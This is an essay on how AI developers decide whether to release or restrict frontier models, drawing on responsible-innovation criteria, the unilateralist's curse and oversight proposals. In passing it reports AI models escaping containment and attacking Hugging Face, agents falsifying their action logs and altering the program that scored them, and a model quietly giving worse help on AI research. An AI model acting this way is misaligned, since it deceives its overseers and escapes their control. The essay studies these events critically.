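Anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion are criteria for how people decide. They don't measure the outcome, since a company can reach a cautious decision carelessly or release something harmful after a careful process. The table grades the eight cases against these criteria, with separate rows for the two open-weight models. The grades are rough, and a reasonable reader could move several up or down a step.

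| Case | Anticipation | Reflexivity | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Partly: OpenAI named likely misuses but had measured little by February | Partly: it called the decision an experiment and set a date to discuss it | Partly: outsiders commented on drafts, and four groups got larger models |
| NeurIPS impact statements | Partly: authors had to consider harm, but only after finishing the work | Met: the organisers measured their reviewers' disagreement and changed the rules | Partly: specialists reviewed flagged papers, and authors could revise them |
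| Protein designs | Met: the team looked for the flaw and got it fixed before publishing | Partly: it justified each omission but named no evidence that would end the restriction | Partly: it consulted widely, but rejected applicants can complain only to the holder |
| DeepMind's publication rules | Unclear: outsiders cannot see how reviewers weigh harm | Missed: the rules reportedly mix commercial and other reasons | Missed: the public does not know which papers exist |
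| gpt-oss | Met: OpenAI trained the model for harm to see how dangerous it could become | Partly: it had a threshold, but also used a baseline that rivals kept raising | Partly: outsiders improved the tests, and OpenAI judged the results |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Partly: Moonshot removed hacking material, but its score does not cover retraining | Missed: it fixed the date for releasing the weights before anyone had used the model | Unclear: reports name nobody whom Moonshot consulted |
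| Mythos Preview | Partly: Anthropic saw the hacking danger but missed rare misbehaviour | Partly: it admitted mistakes but set no clear end to the restriction | Partly: partners got access, and others had no appeal |
| US order | Partly: officials acted before any known harm but also cut off defenders | Missed: they gave no reasons or criteria | Missed: Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply, and users had no say |
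| OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 | Partly: tests stopped GPT-6.1, but it took escapes to stop training | Partly: OpenAI published its conditions and judged for itself when it had met them | Partly: most outside evaluators arrived afterwards |

### Foreseeing harm while there is time to act

Collingridge's dilemma is that people cannot tell early on what a technology will do, and by the time they can, they have built businesses and habits around it. Being able to switch the technology off solves only part of this problem. The US government took Fable 5 offline three days after its release, and the shutdown still disrupted work people had started doing with it.

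Unlike most inventors, AI developers can test a working model for a while before anyone outside uses it, so they can learn a lot about it while they still control it. OpenAI used this period for gpt-oss, which it postponed twice, as Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model* reports. But the July attack on Hugging Face and the September escape both happened during testing or training, so the period before release is no longer reliably safe when a model can hack.

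Test results shaped the decisions on the protein designs, gpt-oss, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. The US order followed a report from another company, and OpenAI paused training after its models escaped. Neither test results nor a specific event prompted OpenAI to delay GPT-2 in 2019. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, describes that delay as general precaution by a company that did not know what it had, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was finding real flaws in real software. Specific evidence is easier for others to check, and it suggests when a restriction can end. But if developers wait for it, the dangerous ability already exists by the time anyone acts.

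Developers were best at foreseeing deliberate misuse by outsiders. OpenAI anticipated propagandists using GPT-2, and Anthropic anticipated attackers using Mythos Preview. They were worse at foreseeing what their own models and systems would do. An early version of Mythos Preview posted details of its escape method online, which Anthropic's one-day review had given no reason to expect. OpenAI assumed in its safety case that its research model could not reach the internet, but the model did. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that late in its evaluations it had found oversights that risked making it underestimate what the model could do and overestimate how well monitoring the model's written reasoning would work. It was not confident that it had found every such problem.

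Boyarskaya and colleagues offer an explanation based on a distinction from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. He distinguished failures of nerve, where people can't imagine that something entirely new will be possible, from failures of imagination, where their picture of the future is too simple. They think failures of nerve matter less in AI now, because people readily believe that AI can do almost anything.

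Boyarskaya and colleagues read the impact statements in 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2020 to see how researchers imagine harm. Some researchers thought of harm only as war or mass disaster, or assumed that only users, never developers, would have bad intentions. Others treated a technical advance as a benefit in itself. In the better statements, researchers considered several groups of people, admitted uncertainty, or asked whether a safeguard could itself do damage. The study illustrates each tendency with quotations but does not count how often it occurred.

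The habit of treating users as the source of danger fits the companies' record fairly well. As a remedy, Boyarskaya and colleagues suggest starting with everyone a system might affect, including people who never use it, and then asking what the system lets each of them do. They also warn that people find new uses for general tools. For example, developers built programs to judge the mood of product reviews, and others later used such programs to predict suicidal intent.

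For Project Glasswing, the most important non-users were the maintainers who would receive the reports of flaws. Anthropic partly foresaw the difficulty of handling them. At launch, it listed sorting reports and automating repairs among the subjects it might later give advice on. By May, it was writing that progress now depended on how fast people could check, disclose and repair flaws. If Anthropic had asked maintainers beforehand how many reports they could handle, it might have sent the reports more slowly from the start.

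### Examining one's own position

Decision-makers who have examined their own position should be able to say what they stand to gain, but companies more readily mentioned what they lost by being cautious. In August, OpenAI wrote that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic did publish the price Glasswing partners would pay once their free use ran out, so readers could see that the programme was also commercial.

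Companies have to be more candid when they sell shares. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October 2026, reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and could not cancel about 80% of it. The article was campaigning against the share offering, but its argument that such commitments give companies a strong incentive not to pause is sound. Anthropic could use some of the computers to serve customers during a pause in training, which weakens the incentive, but it would still need better models to earn back that much money.

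An incentive like this is a good reason for a company to write down in advance what would make it stop or change course. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, because it set its High threshold before it had the test results. In several other cases, developers set a date instead of naming a finding that would change their decision. OpenAI promised to discuss GPT-2 again in six months, DeepMind reportedly held "strategic" papers for the same length of time, and Moonshot announced the day on which it would release its weights. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman's explanation of the first training pause. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Outsiders cannot check whether that condition has been met, because it depends on OpenAI's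 own judgment.

The companies were better at reviewing their decisions afterwards. Anthropic promised to report on Glasswing within 90 days and published its first update after about six weeks. OpenAI revised its account of GPT-6 Astra six days after launch. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how its honeypot test, which presents a model with tempting targets, related to that training. This matters because a perfect score means less if the model was trained on similar cases. OpenAI added that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Anyone deciding whether to trust Astra would have wanted this information on launch day.

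A safety team may reflect carefully on whether a model has crossed a threshold without asking whether the company chose the right thresholds. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares companies' safety frameworks with their compliance frameworks for signs of how they choose which risks to prioritise. Of Anthropic's two definitions of "catastrophic", for example, only the one written for legal compliance clearly covers a large cyberattack.

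Thoughtful staff will not necessarily notice such gaps or manage to close them. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They chose this field because people in it share a strong ethical purpose, so indifference could not easily explain why some concerns were not acted on. They found that people's institutions and professions affected which problems they noticed and which they could act on. Some concerns led to changes in the system, while others were narrowed or postponed.

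Technical choices can hide ethical ones. Developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing an indicator therefore also means choosing whom the police may wrongly suspect. Deciding what counts as a catastrophe is a similar choice, although fourteen interviews in another field cannot show what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

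It therefore matters who is responsible for questioning the framework. ETV Bharat mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Specialists can judge a model well in their own field, but somebody else has to ask whether the list of fields is complete.

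OpenAI questioned its framework after the summer's events, writing on 18 August that it needed an approach extending beyond the current one. Anthropic went further in the Mythos Preview system card, where it said it was alarming that the world seemed on course to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. It still kept developing such models. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note that people may keep an arrangement going while recognising its limits.

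Questioning a framework can also weaken it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it seriously examined its old assumptions and explained its reasons, but it also dropped its most demanding commitment. A company that can revise its rules at any time can revise any that become inconvenient. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want companies to answer to standards that they cannot change for day-to-day convenience. A more modest safeguard would apply a revised rule only to models that the company has not yet begun to test. Anthropic could then have corrected its threshold for novel weapons without rewriting a rule that already applied to Mythos Preview.

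### Four degrees of inclusion

A company may say it "involved" outsiders whether it merely informed them, consulted them, gave them access to a model, or let them object and had to answer their objections.

Some of the people affected were not informed in time. OpenAI announced its first training pause after it had ended. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used methods on their websites similar to those in the Hugging Face attack, though less extensive. Neither was involved as a customer or had any part in deciding how OpenAI would test its models.

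Consultation can change a decision before it is final. The Microsoft team changed what it published after hearing from agencies, experts and peer reviewers, and OpenAI adopted half of the recommendations on its gpt-oss tests. Anthropic included outside testers' results in its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, but the testers had no part in the judgment. Anthropic's own specialists wrote up the findings, colleagues commented on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination.

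Access helps those who get it but gives them no formal say over release. Glasswing partners probably had some informal influence, since Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with them, with open-source maintainers and with the US government before adding about 150 organisations. Organisations that had never been given access had no such channel.

People with no formal right to object can sometimes do so effectively. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model gave deliberately worse help with some AI research and did not tell users. After angry criticism from developers and researchers, Anthropic changed the model to refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and to tell the user either way, according to the article *Behold Mythos!*. The critics succeeded partly because they were customers or had a large audience. A volunteer maintainer with too many bug reports has much less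 influence.

Yoshino and Lemos describe what a real right to object would need. Overseers must be able to make decisions that bind the company, choose their own members and keep their funding when they displease the company. They should also come from many parts of the world and publish their reasons. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on social media content, so they know this kind of board well and have a stake in its reputation. A board for AI would have to rule before a company releases a model's weights, because no board can reverse that release, whereas a social network can restore a post it wrongly removed.

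### Who should decide what is safe enough

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. They say that the dangers from advanced models fall on everyone, and that companies with an interest in selling those models have set most of the thresholds for acceptable risk. Governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety. Newman and colleagues therefore want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check whether models have crossed them. They also want the thresholds to include a margin of safety, because nobody can measure these risks exactly.

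Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers these three. Different groups worry about different harms, so including more people could improve anticipation.

By this standard, the arrangements of 2026 do not go far enough. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that the restriction of Mythos Preview depended on the discretion of a few executives. Hatheway thinks a government review designed with the companies would be little better, especially if it had no power to stop a release. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the September accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

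Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Newman and colleagues hesitate to call industry initiatives independent when the leading developers provide nearly all the money, so this body's independence would depend largely on who funded it and who could overrule it.

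The main reply to Newman and colleagues is that wide consultation is slow and can spread hazardous information. The protein team took at least a year and a half to decide what to publish. If a company takes that long to decide what to do with a hacking model, an open-weight equivalent will probably appear first. Anyone who learns of an unpatched flaw could also leak it.

These objections are strong against consulting the public about a particular flaw or model, but much weaker against letting the public help write thresholds. People can debate how much help with a weapon is too much without learning how to build one, and long before any company has a model to release. A smaller group with security clearance could then apply the threshold quickly. The main weakness is that someone must interpret the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depended on the words "significant help",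 and the company decided what they meant. If the same few people interpret every threshold in private, the public will have less influence than it seems, so those people should at least publish their interpretations.

### What the criteria can settle

Even a good process can leave people divided. The biosecurity board that reviewed the influenza papers in 2012 was still split over one of them after hearing new evidence. Its members disagreed about how to weigh a possible attack against a possible health benefit, and none of the criteria settles that. Boyarskaya and colleagues mention "wicked problems", which have no true or false solutions, only ones that are better or worse for some people. Many release decisions seem to be of this kind.

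A decision reached through a poor process can still be right. The US order against Fable 5 did badly on reflexivity and inclusion. It would still have been right if Amazon's technique had unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities, but the process gave outsiders no good way to find out whether it had. Better reasons and wider consultation mainly make mistakes easier to notice and correct, provided somebody is willing and able to correct them.

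That proviso is responsiveness, the fourth criterion in Stilgoe and colleagues' framework. Without it, a developer could foresee a harm, admit its commercial interest, consult a wide range of people and still release the model as planned. OpenAI did respond when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. But Digital Trends reports that, while still looking for the cause of the bad behaviour, OpenAI hoped to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. This is sensible if the fault came from later training, which is likely because OpenAI described a trade-off that such training creates. If the fault is in the base model, future models built on it could have the same problem.

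## What the frameworks assume about who can act

A developer may foresee a harm, admit its own interests and consult the right people, and still fail to prevent the harm because another developer publishes the same work. Safety frameworks, conference reviews and the criteria from responsible innovation all guide someone who is making a decision. They help only if that decision determines what happens. This requires that one actor controls the release, that the release happens at a single moment, and that the actor can bear the consequences of refusing. Someone also has to use the time gained by refusing, and a person has to be able to check the work before it matters.

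### Several people with the same secret

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. If each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the person with the most favourable view of it effectively decides for all of them.

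Suppose five laboratories have a result that would do more harm than good if published. Each is careful and wants to act for the common good, but has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each laboratory and *n* is the number of laboratories. There is a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance that all five hold back, and so a 67% chance that at least one publishes. With ten laboratories, that chance rises to 89%.

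In the full model, each laboratory estimates the value of publishing with a random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A mildly harmful result is more likely to be published than a disastrous one, because a smaller error can make it look beneficial. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each laboratory has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of four laboratories does so is about 50%.

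The laboratories could do much better by agreeing on a rule. The table assumes that each of the five laboratories judges a result correctly four times out of five, whether it is harmful or useful.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of publishing a useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| One laboratory decides for all | 20% | 80% |
| The majority decides | 6% | 94% |
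| Everyone must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

If everyone must agree before anyone can act, a single pessimist can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same "unilateralist's curse" that arises when a single optimist can go ahead with something harmful.

Sharing evidence also helps, though it may spread the dangerous information. A laboratory that cannot talk to other laboratories should ask how valuable publication would be if everyone else had decided against it, because its own choice makes a difference only in that case.

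The formula exaggerates the problem if the laboratories make the same mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five laboratories shared every error, the chance of publication would fall back to 20%, but a vote would no longer correct their mistakes. Commercial rivalry makes the problem worse, because a company that profits from publishing is more likely to find reasons to publish.

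Bostrom and colleagues admit that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, relies on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that unilateral action may have helped mainly because earlier scholars were too deferential. Both points are plausible but hard to test. A simpler reason for caution about open weights is that a laboratory can release them later if it was wrong to withhold them, but it cannot undo a release.

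GPT-2 fits the model fairly well, since several groups that replicated it held back from publishing and one did not. A vote might have helped, but it is hard to say who should have voted. A vote among the groups able to publish would leave out the people whom misuse might harm and any laboratory that never started the project because it thought it unwise. It would also be unfair to count the vote of a group that intended to publish regardless of the result.

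### Many decisions before and after release

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to call minor. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff in February 2026, to selected partners in April and to many more partners in June. A week later, it sold a filtered model of the same class to the public. Someone who reviewed only the public release would have started more than three months after staff got access.

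Anthropic has since added an earlier decision point. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors, up from the 24 hours it gave Mythos Preview. The new wait may still be too short, because Anthropic took weeks to discover Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

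### The cost of refusing

Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that shared safety standards were essential to keep cautious developers from falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this argument, writing that a company that pauses alone may give up years of progress and fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer.

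How much ground a company loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses. OpenAI remained among the leading developers after its short pauses. The risk of falling behind is therefore a good reason to set common rules for long pauses, but it does little to justify refusing a short one.

Developers may also be unable to refuse a government. Anthropic took two models offline within hours of receiving the export-control order in June, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 on request. In both cases, the company's framework had little effect on who could use the models.

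### Time gained and time used

OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 gained about six months, since outsiders released the first public replica of the full model 189 days after the announcement. Anthropic itself released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, with filters over the dangerous abilities. An attacker who wanted an unfiltered model had to wait for the weights of Kimi K3, which came out 111 days after the Mythos announcement and was less reliable at simulated attacks.

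The length of a delay matters less than what people do with it. The DNA companies needed only a week or two to make a first fix to their screening software, because they knew what to repair and had the staff. With Mythos Preview, the repairs depended on volunteers, who still had most of the reported flaws to fix less than three weeks before Fable 5 came out. With GPT-2 there was nothing to repair, and researchers used the time to study the model and build a detector that was not good enough.

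A developer that restricts a model should therefore say who will do what before the restriction ends, and should first ask those people whether they can do it. Without such a plan, a longer restriction may only postpone the harm.

### Checking in time

In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in the company's training and testing systems. Although they had full access, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Some agents had also altered the program that scored them and falsified the logs of their actions, so part of the evidence was unreliable.

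*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that developers may begin letting AI agents choose research questions and make the final decision on whether to proceed. A misaligned agent in that position could approve safety experiments that waste resources. Each approval might look reasonable, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could miss the pattern. Companies could still keep such decisions for people. But if agents produce far more proposals than anyone can read, a person who signs them all is not really deciding.

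### An older critique of responsible innovation

Blok and Lemmens (2015) had already raised several of these problems in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, a general critique of the field from which anticipation, reflexivity and inclusion come. They complained that the field's theorists had mostly studied academic research, although most innovation happens in companies. The theorists wanted innovators and the people affected to share information and respond to one another, which Blok and Lemmens called naive for reasons to do with power, information and foresight.

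Some participants have more power than others to define the problem. If a company asks outsiders how to release a model safely, it has already decided to build it. Investors bear the financial risk, so they will insist on making the final decision. Outside groups also have reasons not to take part. A charity that helps to shape a product may share the blame if the product does harm, and it can no longer criticise the company as freely.

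Companies also compete by knowing things that others do not, so they lose an advantage if they share that knowledge with everyone. Blok and Lemmens add that a company can exploit its private knowledge by making unjustified claims about a product to attract investment or public support.

Even complete openness would not make the future predictable. Many groups took part in developing biofuels, which seemed renewable and less polluting. But farmers then grew more crops for fuel, food prices rose, and people in developing countries suffered most. Blok and Lemmens conclude that talk of responsibility means little if nobody can foresee the consequences.

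The objection about foresight is the weakest when applied to AI models. Nobody can predict all of a model's effects on society, but OpenAI could train gpt-oss to be harmful and measure the result before releasing it. A developer can be responsible for running such a test without being responsible for every distant effect.

Knowing a company's training method helps competitors a great deal, but knowing who can stop a training run hardly helps them at all, so a company has much less excuse for keeping that person's name secret. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on this difference when they ask companies to publish how they make decisions.

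The point about power is harder to answer, because an invitation to a meeting does not give anyone the authority to change its outcome. René von Schomberg, whose definition of responsible innovation Blok and Lemmens criticise, observes in *Why Responsible Innovation* (2019) that states take responsibility for the risks of new products and leave the benefits to the market, while funding particular technologies to make their economies more competitive. Public policy therefore creates some of the competitive pressure on companies, and a government that funds research can attach conditions to the money.

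Blok and Lemmens suggest studying open-source and other shared forms of innovation, where these faults may be less severe. In AI, open weights reduce the inequality of information, but they also greatly increase the number of people who can act alone, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the people who are supposed to control AI. They say a person has control if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and if they have something to lose by failing to act. They think companies gradually give this control away as they delegate more work to AI, until nobody can refuse. They want every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public, and propose a measure for each.

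| Question | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Who inside can refuse, and who answers for going ahead? | A record of each important decision, made beforehand, with the name of the person responsible and any objections |
| Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? | A supervisor inside the company, with independent funding and the power to stop certain actions |
| What happens if AI builds AI faster than people can check it? | Two published figures, the time taken to build a model and the time taken to check it, and a rule for what the company must finish before the next step |

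An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its power to stop may say so. On this view, the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A count of stops is ambiguous because a high count could mean either careful supervision or a badly run laboratory.

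Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps. First, a company can publish its answers immediately and on its own. A contract would then give an outsider the power to stop training or release, and eventually a law would bind companies that refuse to sign. They ask only for the first step now, which is realistic, but publication alone would not change who makes the decisions. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, an interest they declare.

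The comparison with rocket launches, in which a "no-go" from any station holds the launch, brings back the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one person's mistake can now block an action. If ten people each have a 5% chance of objecting wrongly, the chance of a mistaken hold is about 40%. That may be acceptable for a training run, which the company can restart the next day. It is also acceptable for releasing open weights, which no one can undo. For smaller decisions, the delays could become intolerable, and people would probably learn not to object. To address this, the proposal limits the supervisor to a short, published list of actions and allows a fast appeal.

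### A test on the September escape

OpenAI's response to the escape of September 2026 is a good test case for the questions because someone did stop a run. The company can give the dates of the escape and the restart, and say how long the alert and the shutdown took. But it is unclear who decided to stop the run, who decided to resume training, and whether anyone objected.

No outsider could overrule the decision to resume. OpenAI announced it on 23 October, 22 days after the fact, so no outsider could have argued against it in time. OpenAI had set a condition for resuming, similar to the rule in the third measure, but judged for itself whether it had met that condition. It published no figure for how long an independent check would take.

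OpenAI therefore has a partial answer to the first question and no satisfactory answer to the other two. Under the proposal, a named supervisor could have questioned the restart but would not have closed the network gap through which the model escaped. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume working containment and monitoring.

### Employees, boards, evaluators and investors

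Employees often learn of a danger first. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Some employees of leading companies have endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence. A resignation can draw attention, but training continues without the person who left. Employees would have much more influence if many refused together, or if any employee could halt work without punishment, as workers on a Toyota production line can. Their influence will probably shrink as AI agents take over more of the research.

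A company's board can overrule its executives, so it is the obvious body to hear a safety team's objection. But nobody has reported a board overruling executives in any of the eight cases. A board also depends on executives for much of its information, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want unresolved concerns to go to the board within a fixed time and then to an independent body.

Outside evaluators now have good access to some companies, but they can only warn and publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them with bank supervisors, who do not depend on the bank for their pay and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund to which participating laboratories contribute. But having legal powers does not ensure that a supervisor will use them. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years without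 using its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Investors could refuse to fund a company that cannot answer the three questions. The largest funds have a reason to do so, because they also own shares in the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that would suffer if an AI system failed. But investors have put a great deal of money into rapid progress and would lose some of it in a long pause. They also have the most leverage before a company raises money, because selling shares later only passes them to another owner and gives up the right to vote.

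### Courts

Courts can issue binding orders, and four nonprofits asked for one on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

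The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as an AI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library, and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers. Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

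This is strong evidence that the companies knew of the risk. Using it in court could discourage executives from talking about danger, though a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks to investors anyway.

The order would be hard to apply. A court would have to decide whether a new model that was better at programming but worse at biology was "more capable". Each company would stop at its own current level, so the leader would keep its lead over the other four. Companies outside the suit could carry on, including the Chinese developers and Amazon, which unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December.

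State governments have brought narrower cases. Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports. This is a fair objection to using lawsuits against one company to set rules for an industry, though it does not excuse the attack.

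### Legislatures

A legislature can bind every developer in its country, including those that would never join a voluntary agreement. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison and describes the bill's chances in Congress as poor. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

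The bill's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Los Angeles Times article describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, which is a higher bar. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. This objection is strong against the "match or exceed" wording, since current models already match people at many tasks. Congress could answer it with a narrower definition, but would then have to decide how much more capable than today's models a system may become.

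An American law would also leave other countries free to decide. Bostrom and colleagues note that national rules can move the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a technology is the most likely to allow it. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Sanders cites as a precedent the nuclear treaty between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, under which the two countries let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a limit on AI they would have to establish what the chips in a data centre were computing, and a government could fairly worry that the inspectors would also learn how to build the model.
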